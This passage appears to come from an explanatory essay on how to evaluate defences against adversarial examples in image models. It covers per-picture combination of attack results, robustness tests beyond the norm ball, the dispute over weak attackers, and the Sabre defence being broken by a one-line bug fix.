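They also want results combined picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 pictures and another fools it on 30, including 10 of the same pictures. The model's accuracy is 70% against each attack alone, but it withstands both on only 50 pictures.

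Both papers recommend tests outside the norm ball. The guidelines suggest rotations, common kinds of damage and random noise for any defence that claims general robustness. The critique proposes using families of harmless changes that the defender has not trained on as a main measure of progress. Such tests give more reliable numbers than a search for the worst case, but they can miss one-in-a-billion failures.

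Researchers disagree more sharply about weak attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common, and want papers to measure the human effort an attack takes as well as the number of queries. According to the guidelines, there is no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that a defence exists. A company that wants to reduce everyday fraud has good reason to agree with Apruzzese and colleagues, but it needs to know which attackers a product was built to stop.

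Sabre, a more recent defence, shows the trouble that an unstated limit can cause. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break it. Sabre's designers replied that gradient-free attacks were outside its scope. The original paper had not stated this limit, and an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.
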